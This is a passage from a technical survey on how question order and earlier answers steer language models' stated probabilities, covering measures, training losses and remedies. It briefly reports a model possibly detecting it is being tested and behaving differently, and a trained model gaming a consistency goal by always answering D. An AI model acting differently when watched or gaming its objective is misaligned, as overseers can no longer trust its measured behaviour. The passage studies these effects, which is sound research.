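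Kang's study shows that a test can pass every technical check and still be uninformative. It covers one small model with its reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show how common saturation is.

### Predicting a change of mind

Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. More generally, if a reasoner uses all the information it has, nobody with the same information should be able to predict the direction of its next change of mind. This is the martingale property. If $b_t$ is a belief at time $t$, then

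$$E[\,b_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at } t\,] = b_t$$

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a language model's own sequence of answers, which add no outside information. If the property also held after every question a questioner could ask, no choice of questions could change the average final credence, just as no betting system can beat a fair coin. Individual conversations could still end at different credences.

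He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure. They collected many cases in which a model reasoned about a question, then fitted a straight line that predicts the change in its belief from its initial belief:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \beta_0 + \text{error}$$

The Martingale Score is the slope, $\beta_1$, of a linear regression of the change in a belief on its starting value. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise more than those that start low, a pattern called entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% rises, on average, 5 percentage points more than one that starts at 30%.

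The study tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a debate forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each point. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive, indicating entrenchment, in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. All three exceptions came from the paper task, under instructions to argue only for the model's initial view, which should have increased entrenchment. Setups with scores further from zero also tended to forecast less accurately. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was markedly less prone to entrenchment than the others.

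The score can miss steering entirely. If a sequence of questions raises every credence by 10 points, the slope is zero and the whole effect appears in $\beta_0$, which the score does not include. The drifting answerer would get a negative score. Suppose it answers 90% to a question just before each target, and $w$ is 0.4. A target at 30% rises by 24 points and one at 70% rises by 8, so the slope is (8 − 24)/(70 − 30), or −0.4. Researchers usually interpret a negative score as overreaction to new information, but the drifting answerer received none.

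Noise in the measurements also produces a negative score. If an initial belief looks too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower even if the real belief hasn't changed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that with measurement noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a perfectly rational reasoner gets a score of about

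$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \sigma^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ is the variance of the true beliefs. If the beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise one of 10, the score is −0.2, which is larger than most of the scores that He and colleagues found. Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the belief from one step earlier, whose noise is independent of the noise in the later measurements:

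$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

In a simulation of a rational reasoner, the correction changed the score from −0.035 to 0.002. Independent noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because it lowers the score.

Akke and colleagues' own results were the opposite, however. They had five leading models choose experiments in chemistry and biology and revise their views as results came in. The corrected scores were negative, which means the models overreacted to the data. A model might therefore entrench its views while it reasons alone and overreact when evidence arrives.

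They also used a measure that compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it resolves. For a yes/no event with successive credences $p_0$ to $p_T$, a rational reasoner satisfies, on average,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - p_{t-1})^2 = p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)$$

If a credence goes from 25% to 35%, then to 20% and back to 25%, its squared changes add up to 0.035 on the left-hand side, but the right-hand side is zero because the uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start. A test that uses only the final answer would miss this movement, although a user who stopped after the first change would have left with 35%. Noise inflates this measure too, so it needs a similar correction.

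### The model that always answers 50%

A model that answers 50% to every question passes most of these tests. Its mean shift and order variance are zero, its reachable interval is a single point, and its beliefs never change, so they never change predictably. Its credences also allow no arbitrage profit from bets on an event and its opposite. But its answers are useless, so path-independence can't be the only goal.

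Accuracy scores can identify a model that avoids order effects by always answering 50%. Imel and Qi note that this constant answer has a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.25 whatever happens. A model that answers 80% for events that happen 80% of the time and 20% for events that happen 20% of the time scores 0.16. If the order of the questions pushed each of its answers up or down by 10 points at random, its score would worsen only to 0.17, and it would still forecast far better than the constant model.

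Checking calibration alone wouldn't be enough. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proves that a series of forecasts followed by the outcome forms a martingale only if the final forecast is calibrated, meaning that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. But if half of the events in a test happen, a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score depends both on calibration and on how well a model tells likely events from unlikely ones.

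Outcomes can take years to arrive, so a researcher also needs a quicker test of whether the model moves when it should. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. In other conversations, Jhang added a sentence that people had written to make the statement either more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. If $p_S$ is the probability after the strengthening sentence, $p_W$ the probability after the weakening one and $p_0$ the probability with neither, the average movement in the right direction is

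$$\frac{(p_S - p_0) + (p_0 - p_W)}{2} = \frac{p_S - p_W}{2}$$

This was between 16 and 29 points in all 15 setups, which covered small open models as well as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model that always answers 50% would get zero. Jhang doesn't claim that the movements were the right size, because the people who wrote the sentences supplied only a direction. The test also works badly for extreme answers, since a model that starts at 100% can't go higher.

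Adding such a pair of sentences after each order of the earlier questions would combine the two tests. A good model's credence would be nearly the same after every order, and would then change by a similar, substantial amount when the model was given the evidence. A model that does not revise its answers might give nearly the same credence after every order but fail to change it in response to the evidence.

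### Testing a finished product

Kang and Armstrong both turned off reasoning so they could read the probabilities of the possible answers directly. When a model reasons first, those probabilities depend on the reasoning it happens to write, so the researcher has to sample complete conversations instead. The researcher should also record how much reasoning the model was allowed, and whether the product deletes earlier reasoning or keeps it in the conversation, where it could influence later answers.

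Many products also add a system prompt, an opening instruction that users can't see. Jhang called the models directly, without a system prompt, in eight setups. In others, he reached several models through command-line tools whose system prompts he couldn't control, and he limits his conclusions about them to "the model inside the harness". The same caution applies to route-dependence, because a change of instruction reversed the usual effect of an earlier answer in one of Armstrong's models.

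Memory complicates the baseline because, if a product carries information between conversations, a new conversation may not be a fresh context. The hundredth repetition may then depend on the first 99. The researcher should turn memory off or use a new account for each conversation. A separate test with memory on could show whether questions asked on Monday still affect an answer on Friday.

Long conversations raise a similar problem, because products may cut or summarise the earlier part. A test on the full text could find an order effect that disappears in a product that has deleted the early answers. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) recommends that tests reproduce whatever the product does. When its researchers sent only the last message of a conversation, the answer was materially different in an estimated 45% of cases. Much of that difference is legitimate, since a last message such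 as "which is cheaper?" makes little sense alone.

A model might also detect that it is being tested, because few ordinary users ask for four bare probabilities about the same event in a row. It may then answer more consistently than it otherwise would, which would make the measured effect too small. One check is to put the same questions, in the same orders, into a realistic conversation about planning a documentary on Mars, with the same filler text each time. If the order variance is much larger there, the bare version understates the effect. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested can also help, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

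## Can a model be trained to give the same credence by every route?

Developers train a model by choosing a loss, which measures how bad its answers are, and adjusting the model's weights to reduce it. A loss for question-order effects has to penalise a model that gives the same event a probability of 54% in one conversation and 20% in another. It also has to define which probability the model should have given, and a poor choice can make the model easier to steer.

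### What the answer should agree with

One possible target is the model's first answer about the event in the same conversation. If $x_1$ is that answer and $x_t$ is the answer when the event comes up for the $t$-th time, the loss is

$$L_{\text{first}} = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\sum_{t>1}(x_t - x_1)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over conversations with different histories $h$.

This discourages a model from changing its mind for no reason, but a questioner may have steered the first answer too. Suppose the answerer that drifts towards its last number has $w$ at 0.4 and a fresh-context credence of 30% in the target. It gives the target 54% after giving another event 90%, and 20% after giving another event 5%. If it then repeats 54% in the first conversation and 20% in the second, the loss is zero.

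Training on this loss could also make steering easier. A model that learns to keep its answers close to its earlier ones about the same event might also do so for related events. If $w$ rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the model's answer after it put a related event at 90% would rise from 54% to 78%.

A better target is the fresh-context credence:

$$L_{\text{fresh}} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(c_\theta(E \mid h) - \bar{x}_0)^2\big]$$

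Here $c_\theta(E \mid h)$ is the credence in $E$ that the model being trained gives after history $h$, and $\bar{x}_0$ is the original model's fresh-context credence. The developer has to keep $\bar{x}_0$ fixed, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by moving the model's fresh-context credence towards the steered ones.

The developer could instead replace $\bar{x}_0$ with the average credence over many routes. This makes sense if the earlier questions prompt useful thinking that the model would not do in a fresh conversation, but the average depends on which routes the developer includes.

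| Training target | Credence after an event at 90% | Credence after an event at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54% | 20% |
| First answer in the conversation | 54% | 20% |
| Fresh-context credence | 30% | 30% |
| Average of these two routes | 37% | 37% |

If nine tenths of the training conversations began with the event at 90%, the average would be about 51%, and the model would learn to give the steered answer everywhere.

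The fresh-context target also has a problem, because its credences can be incoherent. In the flood example, they are 40% for the hurricane, 30% for the flood and 20% for any natural hazard. A model that gave these numbers in every conversation would be path-independent, but it would contradict itself whenever a user asked about two of the events. The developer can avoid this by first moving the targets to the closest coherent set, which is 30% for all three.

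This correction also makes the forecasts more accurate. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends an earlier proof that moving incoherent credences to the closest coherent set reduces their total squared error whatever happens:

$$\sum_i(\pi_i - m_i)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i(q_i - m_i)^2 - \sum_i(q_i - \pi_i)^2$$

The original credences are $q_i$, the corrected ones are $\pi_i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the flood example, the total error falls from 0.29 to 0.27 if nothing happens, and from 0.89 to 0.67 if a natural hazard drives people out but no flood does.

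### Training on the model's own answers

No one appears to have published a study that trains a model on conversations differing only in the order of their questions. The closest studies instead vary things like how often a question is asked, the wording or the order of the evidence.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used the first-answer target. They gave a model ten numbers, told it to pick one secretly, and had another model ask yes/no questions about it. After each question, they asked a copy of the conversation which number the model had picked, so the check left no trace in the game. Their loss was

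$$L = \sum_t \big[\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_1) + \beta\, L_{\text{CE}}\big]$$

where $P_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the ten numbers at check $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far it is from the distribution at the first check. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the text of the reply.

Before training, Qwen-2.5-14B changed its secret number on 37% of turns. Training on the first term alone reduced this to 14%, although the number still changed at least once in 95% of games. The first answer is the right target in this game because a player should keep the number they picked, but the model should lower a credence that a questioner has already pushed up.

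*From Drift to Coherence* does the reverse and trains early answers to match later ones. The researchers had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{j<k}\big[H(\hat{p}_k,\, \hat{p}_j)\big]$$

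where $\hat{p}_k$ is the model's average distribution for its $k$-th answer, which the training treats as fixed. The cross-entropy $H$ is smallest when the earlier distribution $\hat{p}_j$ matches it. The drift fell substantially on all three sets of questions.

A model can settle on an answer that is wrong. Without fine-tuning, Llama answered 78% of the questions in one commonsense test correctly when asked once, but only 50% when its answer was taken from a long run of repeats. Putting five independent answers from separate queries into the prompt brought accuracy back to 78%. Fine-tuning kept accuracy at about that level and improved calibration in most comparisons.

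The method would not correct either of the hypothetical answerers. If a user asks the drifting answerer the same question ten times, it mixes its fresh-context credence with an identical number, so it gives the same answer every time. The answerer that changes as little as possible also repeats its answer. This leaves no drift for the training to remove, but a questioner can still steer both answerers by asking about different events.

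### Training with and without the earlier text

Consistency training comes closer to the fresh-context target. It pairs a plain prompt with a version that contains something the model should ignore, and trains the model to respond to both in the same way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. The simpler one takes the model's own response $y$ to the plain prompt and trains the model to produce it after the altered prompt:

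$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid \text{altered prompt}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid \text{plain prompt})$$

The other version trains the network's internal activity on the altered prompt to match its activity on the plain one. Irpan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Gemma models without making them less accurate on ordinary questions. The model's own responses worked better as targets than older ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a reason to use a model's own credences instead of another model's.

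For question order, the plain prompt would be the question about 2040 in a new conversation, and the altered prompt would be the same question asked after others about 2100 and 2032. If the model answers 15% or 45% at random in a new conversation, training it to copy individual answers would teach it to do the same after any earlier questions. Training it on the average, 30%, would remove this random variation as well as the effect of order.

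Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained models on such averages in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They described cases from 20 datasets, such as a student who might drop out, and averaged five separate estimates of the probability from the model. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same facts and told it how bad a wrong decision would be, which should not affect the probability. They then fine-tuned each of six small models to give its original average and choose the action that average implied.

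Even a model whose belief never moves will show some difference in this test, because a single random answer rarely equals the average of five. If $\sigma_C$ is the spread of answers when the costs are present and $\sigma_A$ the spread when they are absent, the expected difference is about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_A^2/5}$$

With both spreads at 5 percentage points, this comes to 4.4 points. After allowing for this noise, Yamin and colleagues found that the costs shifted the untrained models' direct answers by 16 to 24 points. Training reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points. The shift remained small when the researchers described the costs in ways not used in training, but was two to three times as large in new subject areas. A model trained only on questions about space travel might therefore still be easy to steer on wars or elections.

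This is the best available evidence that the fresh-context target works for stated credences. But Yamin and colleagues varied the costs and the wording, not the earlier questions. They also didn't test whether the trained models still responded to new facts in the conversation.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, give a reason to worry about that. They applied four kinds of consistency training to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that each began with a suggested answer. Before training, the models followed both right and wrong suggestions more than half of the time on questions they would otherwise get wrong. After training, they followed both much less, and right suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

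A model can reduce this loss most easily by ignoring every suggestion, and 80% of the suggestions in training were wrong. The suggestions came without supporting evidence, so the result doesn't show that the models would ignore a good argument. Still, the result fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that reducing deference to users can also reduce useful updating. A model trained the same way on question order might learn to ignore everything before the last question, including the news that a rocket had exploded.

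How well the training worked also depended on where the suggestion appeared. When Gupta and colleagues moved it from the start of the prompt to the end, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. The training also helped less against five other kinds of misleading text, including an earlier answer planted in the conversation. Training on question order would therefore need to vary how many questions come first, how long ago the model answered them and how closely they relate to the target.

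*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) introduced a method that rewards a model for giving the suggested answer equally often with and without the suggestion. A model can meet that goal by habitually giving the same answer. One of the Gemma models trained this way answered D to 54% of ordinary questions, whatever anyone suggested, which made it look more resistant to suggestion than it was. The equivalent for credences would be always answering 50%.

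### Penalising contradictions

A developer can also train a model against contradictions without specifying the right credences. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes adding the arbitrage profit, the measure of incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar used, to the training loss. The developer can calculate this profit from the model's answers and the logical links between events, without knowing which events will happen. Andrews doesn't test the proposal by training a model.

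Whether the penalty would prevent steering depends on which answers go into the calculation. In the narrowing chain, the drifting answerer gives 90%, 78%, 61% and 42%. These numbers are coherent, so the penalty is zero, even though the last should be 30%. The developer has to combine answers from different conversations to detect the problem.

The Taiwan example shows how. One user is led to 35% for a blockade or quarantine, and another to 12%. A trader could buy a $100 ticket from the model in the second conversation for $12 and sell one in the first for $35, which gives a certain profit of $23 on tickets with a total face value of $200. The arbitrage profit is 0.115. For two routes to the same event, it is always

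$$\frac{|c(E \mid h) - c(E \mid h')|}{2}$$

The largest value over all permitted routes is half the width of the reachable interval. Penalising it would directly reduce a questioner's control.

Dragonevskiy tested a similar penalty on differences between wordings. The training added the profit of an adversary, which placed the most profitable bets against the model, to the ordinary loss. Some bets exploited different probabilities for a claim and its negation, and others exploited different probabilities for the same claim in Russian and English. The full loss was

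$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{profit} + \mu\,(p - t)^2$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for a claim and $t$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

The last term was essential. In a first experiment without it, two of the four runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B became coherent but lost accuracy. Dragonevskiy found that a model could do this by giving every claim 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. With the accuracy term and a weaker penalty, eight of ten runs met the stability standard set in advance. The average gap between the two languages fell to about 8 percentage points, compared with 23 in models trained only on the task, and accuracy on facts didn't fall. With the accuracy term but no adversary, the gap was 27 points, so the improvement came from the adversary.

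One of four runs still collapsed at 7 billion parameters, although changing the weights of the terms prevented this in a small follow-up. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model was also nearly certain about most claims, which can make an overconfident model look coherent. All of these probabilities came from the model's first token, so the experiments don't show what would happen to stated credences.

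Dragonevskiy also suggests why ordinary training doesn't already solve the problem. Suppose half of the authors in the training data believe a claim and half reject it, and 60% of the believers but only 40% of the sceptics write in a certain style. A model that predicts text perfectly should give the claim a credence of 60% after text in that style and 40% after other text, because the style is evidence about what the author believes. But a user's choice of language or question order may be no evidence about whether the claim is true. More data of the same kind won't teach the model to tell these cases apart, because the loss never compares its answers across contexts.

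A developer could have the adversary choose questions instead of bets. It would search for earlier questions that move the model's credence, and the model would learn to resist them. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a small network learned to find profitable bets without being told which logical relations were real. By the end, it placed 75% of its budget on real relations, up from about half. An adversary that writes its own questions would have a much harder search, and it would have to avoid questions that give the model a good reason to update.

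### Training a model to use evidence well

Several studies address the risk of ignoring evidence by training on the evidence itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini invented reports from sources with known track records. Some reports contained new observations and others only repeated earlier ones. The loss had four parts:

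$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 4L_{\text{repeat}} + 2L_{\text{update}} + L_{\text{order}}$$

The task term rewards correct probabilities. The repeat term penalises any change after a report that adds nothing new, and the order term penalises a difference between the answers when two observations swap places. The update term compares how far the model moves after new evidence $e$ with how far Bayes' rule says it should move, whatever reports came before:

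$$[\,z(h, e) - z(h)\,] - \Delta_{\text{Bayes}}(e)$$

where $z$ is the log-odds of the model's answer and $h$ is the history.

After eight repeats, Qwen3 models trained with only the task term moved by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 73%. With all four terms, they moved by 0.09, which turns 50% into 52%. Each repeat quoted the model's own previous probability, so this is close to a test of self-commitment. The models still updated on new evidence, and their errors in doing so fell by 41% in Qwen3 and 44% in Phi-4-mini. However, the prompts identified which reports were repeats, and the order term applied to evidence, not questions.

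Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, also studied the order of evidence. Their models recommended flights to a user over five rounds and learned about the user's preferences from each choice. A version of Gemma-2 9B trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. Another version, trained on the choices the user actually made, agreed with it 69% of the time.

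Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either model's accuracy. This result doesn't establish path-independence, because individual recommendations can change without affecting accuracy if equal numbers become right and wrong. Since the result was the same for both models, it is also no reason to prefer the Bayesian training for order effects.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* shows that a model can become less sensitive to the order of evidence even when its loss has no term for order. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to estimate the probability $p$ that a biological hypothesis was true, with a reward of $1 - (p - \theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 otherwise. When the model answered without reasoning, putting a strong piece of evidence first in the list added about 4 percentage points to its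 effect before training and 1 point afterwards, from a starting estimate of 50%.

The trained model's updates were also closer to the right size. On a scale where 1 means updates of the right size and lower values mean overreaction, its score rose from 0.13 to 0.89. But another version, which produced probabilities through a separate output instead of writing them, had both the most accurate forecasts and the largest order bias, about 6 points. Rewarding accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that order bias will disappear.

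Two much stronger models had little order bias without this training. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias was indistinguishable from zero, and Claude Opus 5 favoured later evidence by less than 2 points. This is encouraging for current models, but all the evidence came in one message, so the models had no earlier answers to stay consistent with.

A loss for question order could combine the fresh-context target with an update term:

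$$L = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(c_\theta(E \mid h) - \pi_E)^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{h,e}\big[(c_\theta(E \mid h, e) - \pi_{E \mid e})^2\big]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the fresh-context credence after the correction for coherence, and $\pi_{E \mid e}$ is the same credence when the fresh conversation also includes the evidence $e$. The histories $h$ contain only questions and answers that provide no evidence. A model that ignored everything before the last question would do badly on the second term, and one that always answered 50% would do badly on both. The evidence should sometimes come inside a question, such as "How likely is it that the second test flight fails as well?", so that the model doesn't learn to assume that questions never contain evidence.

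This loss would make answers stable around the model's existing views, including the wrong ones. A developer could also reward accuracy on events whose outcomes are known. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training on forecasting outcomes reduced contradictions even though consistency wasn't a goal.

### Remedies that need no training

Users and companies that can't retrain a model can still change how they question it. The table shows five remedies applied to the two hypothetical answerers, which both have 30% credence in the target when asked in a fresh context.

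| Remedy | Answerer that changes as little as possible | Answerer that drifts | Response to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation for each question | 30% | 30% | Loses earlier facts |
| All related events in one message | Depends on the list of events | May drift down the list | Kept |
| Reasoning before answering | Helps if it revises earlier answers | Helps if it reduces $w$ | Kept |
| Record of credences it can't revise | Still steerable | Still steerable | Blocked |
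| Record it can revise | 30% if the record covers all three flood events | 30% if new entries start from fresh-context credences | Kept if the record includes the evidence |

A new conversation removes every effect of the earlier questions. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested this with small models after users had pressed false claims on them. The most affected model gave the right answer in 41 of 46 cases in a new conversation, but in only 16 with the full history. In two other models, the difference was only two cases. A new conversation also removes any facts the user has supplied, so the software would have to carry those over while leaving out the model's earlier answers. Nor does it prevent contradictions between credences given in separate new conversations, so one user could still get 35% for a blockade of Taiwan and another 88% for no blockade.

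Asking about related events together can make the answers coherent, as it did when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 of their questions in one message. But a questioner who chooses the list can still steer the result. If the list contains only the hurricane at 40% and the flood at 30%, the smallest squared change puts both at 35%. With $n$ vivid events that each imply the flood and each start at 40%, it puts the flood at

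$$\frac{40n + 30}{n + 1}\,\%$$

which is 39% for nine events. The model or the developer should therefore choose the related events, and should not count nine variations on one story as nine independent judgements.

Forcing answers to agree can also have mixed results. Dragonevskiy replaced a model's probabilities with the closest coherent set, without training the model. This raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for pairs of claims and their negations, but lowered it by 3.3 points for different wordings of the same claim. The correction can't increase total squared error, but a small change can still move an answer to the wrong side of 50%. The correction also wouldn't help the drifting answerer, whose steered probabilities are already coherent.

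Reasoning before answering has inconsistent effects. In the study of scientific evidence, it shifted weight from the first piece of evidence to later ones by about the same amount before and after training, which nearly removed the bias in one case and slightly reversed it in the other. In the number game, reasoning raised the share of turns on which DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its secret number from 38% to 54%, but lowered it from 100% to 71% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the secrets were things such as animals, reasoning made DeepSeek change its secret less often and Claude more often. Reasoning should help most when it leads the model to an estimate that doesn't depend on its earlier numbers, for example by working from the history of rocket programmes.

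Someone could also use the independent answers from *From Drift to Coherence* to counteract drift. Before the model replies about 2040, the software would ask the same question in several new conversations and insert the answers into the current one. The last number the model sees would then be close to the credence it gives in a new conversation, so the drifting answerer would return to about 30%. The answerer that changes as little as possible would still keep its 40% for the hurricane. Nobody has tested this against steering, and it requires several extra queries for every question.

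A written record could help a model keep its view over a long conversation. In the number game, models kept changing their secret number unless the researchers put it in the conversation. But if the model couldn't revise its record of credences, the record would have the same fault as the first-answer target, because it would preserve whatever the first question produced.

A better record would list each event with its fresh-context credence, the evidence received since then and the current estimate. When a new event came up, the software would get a fresh-context credence for it, and the model would revise all the related estimates together. Without the original credences, the model could mistake an earlier compromise for an independent judgement. In the flood example, the credence in the flood would return to 30% only once the record contained all three events, so the software might have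 to add the wider event itself.
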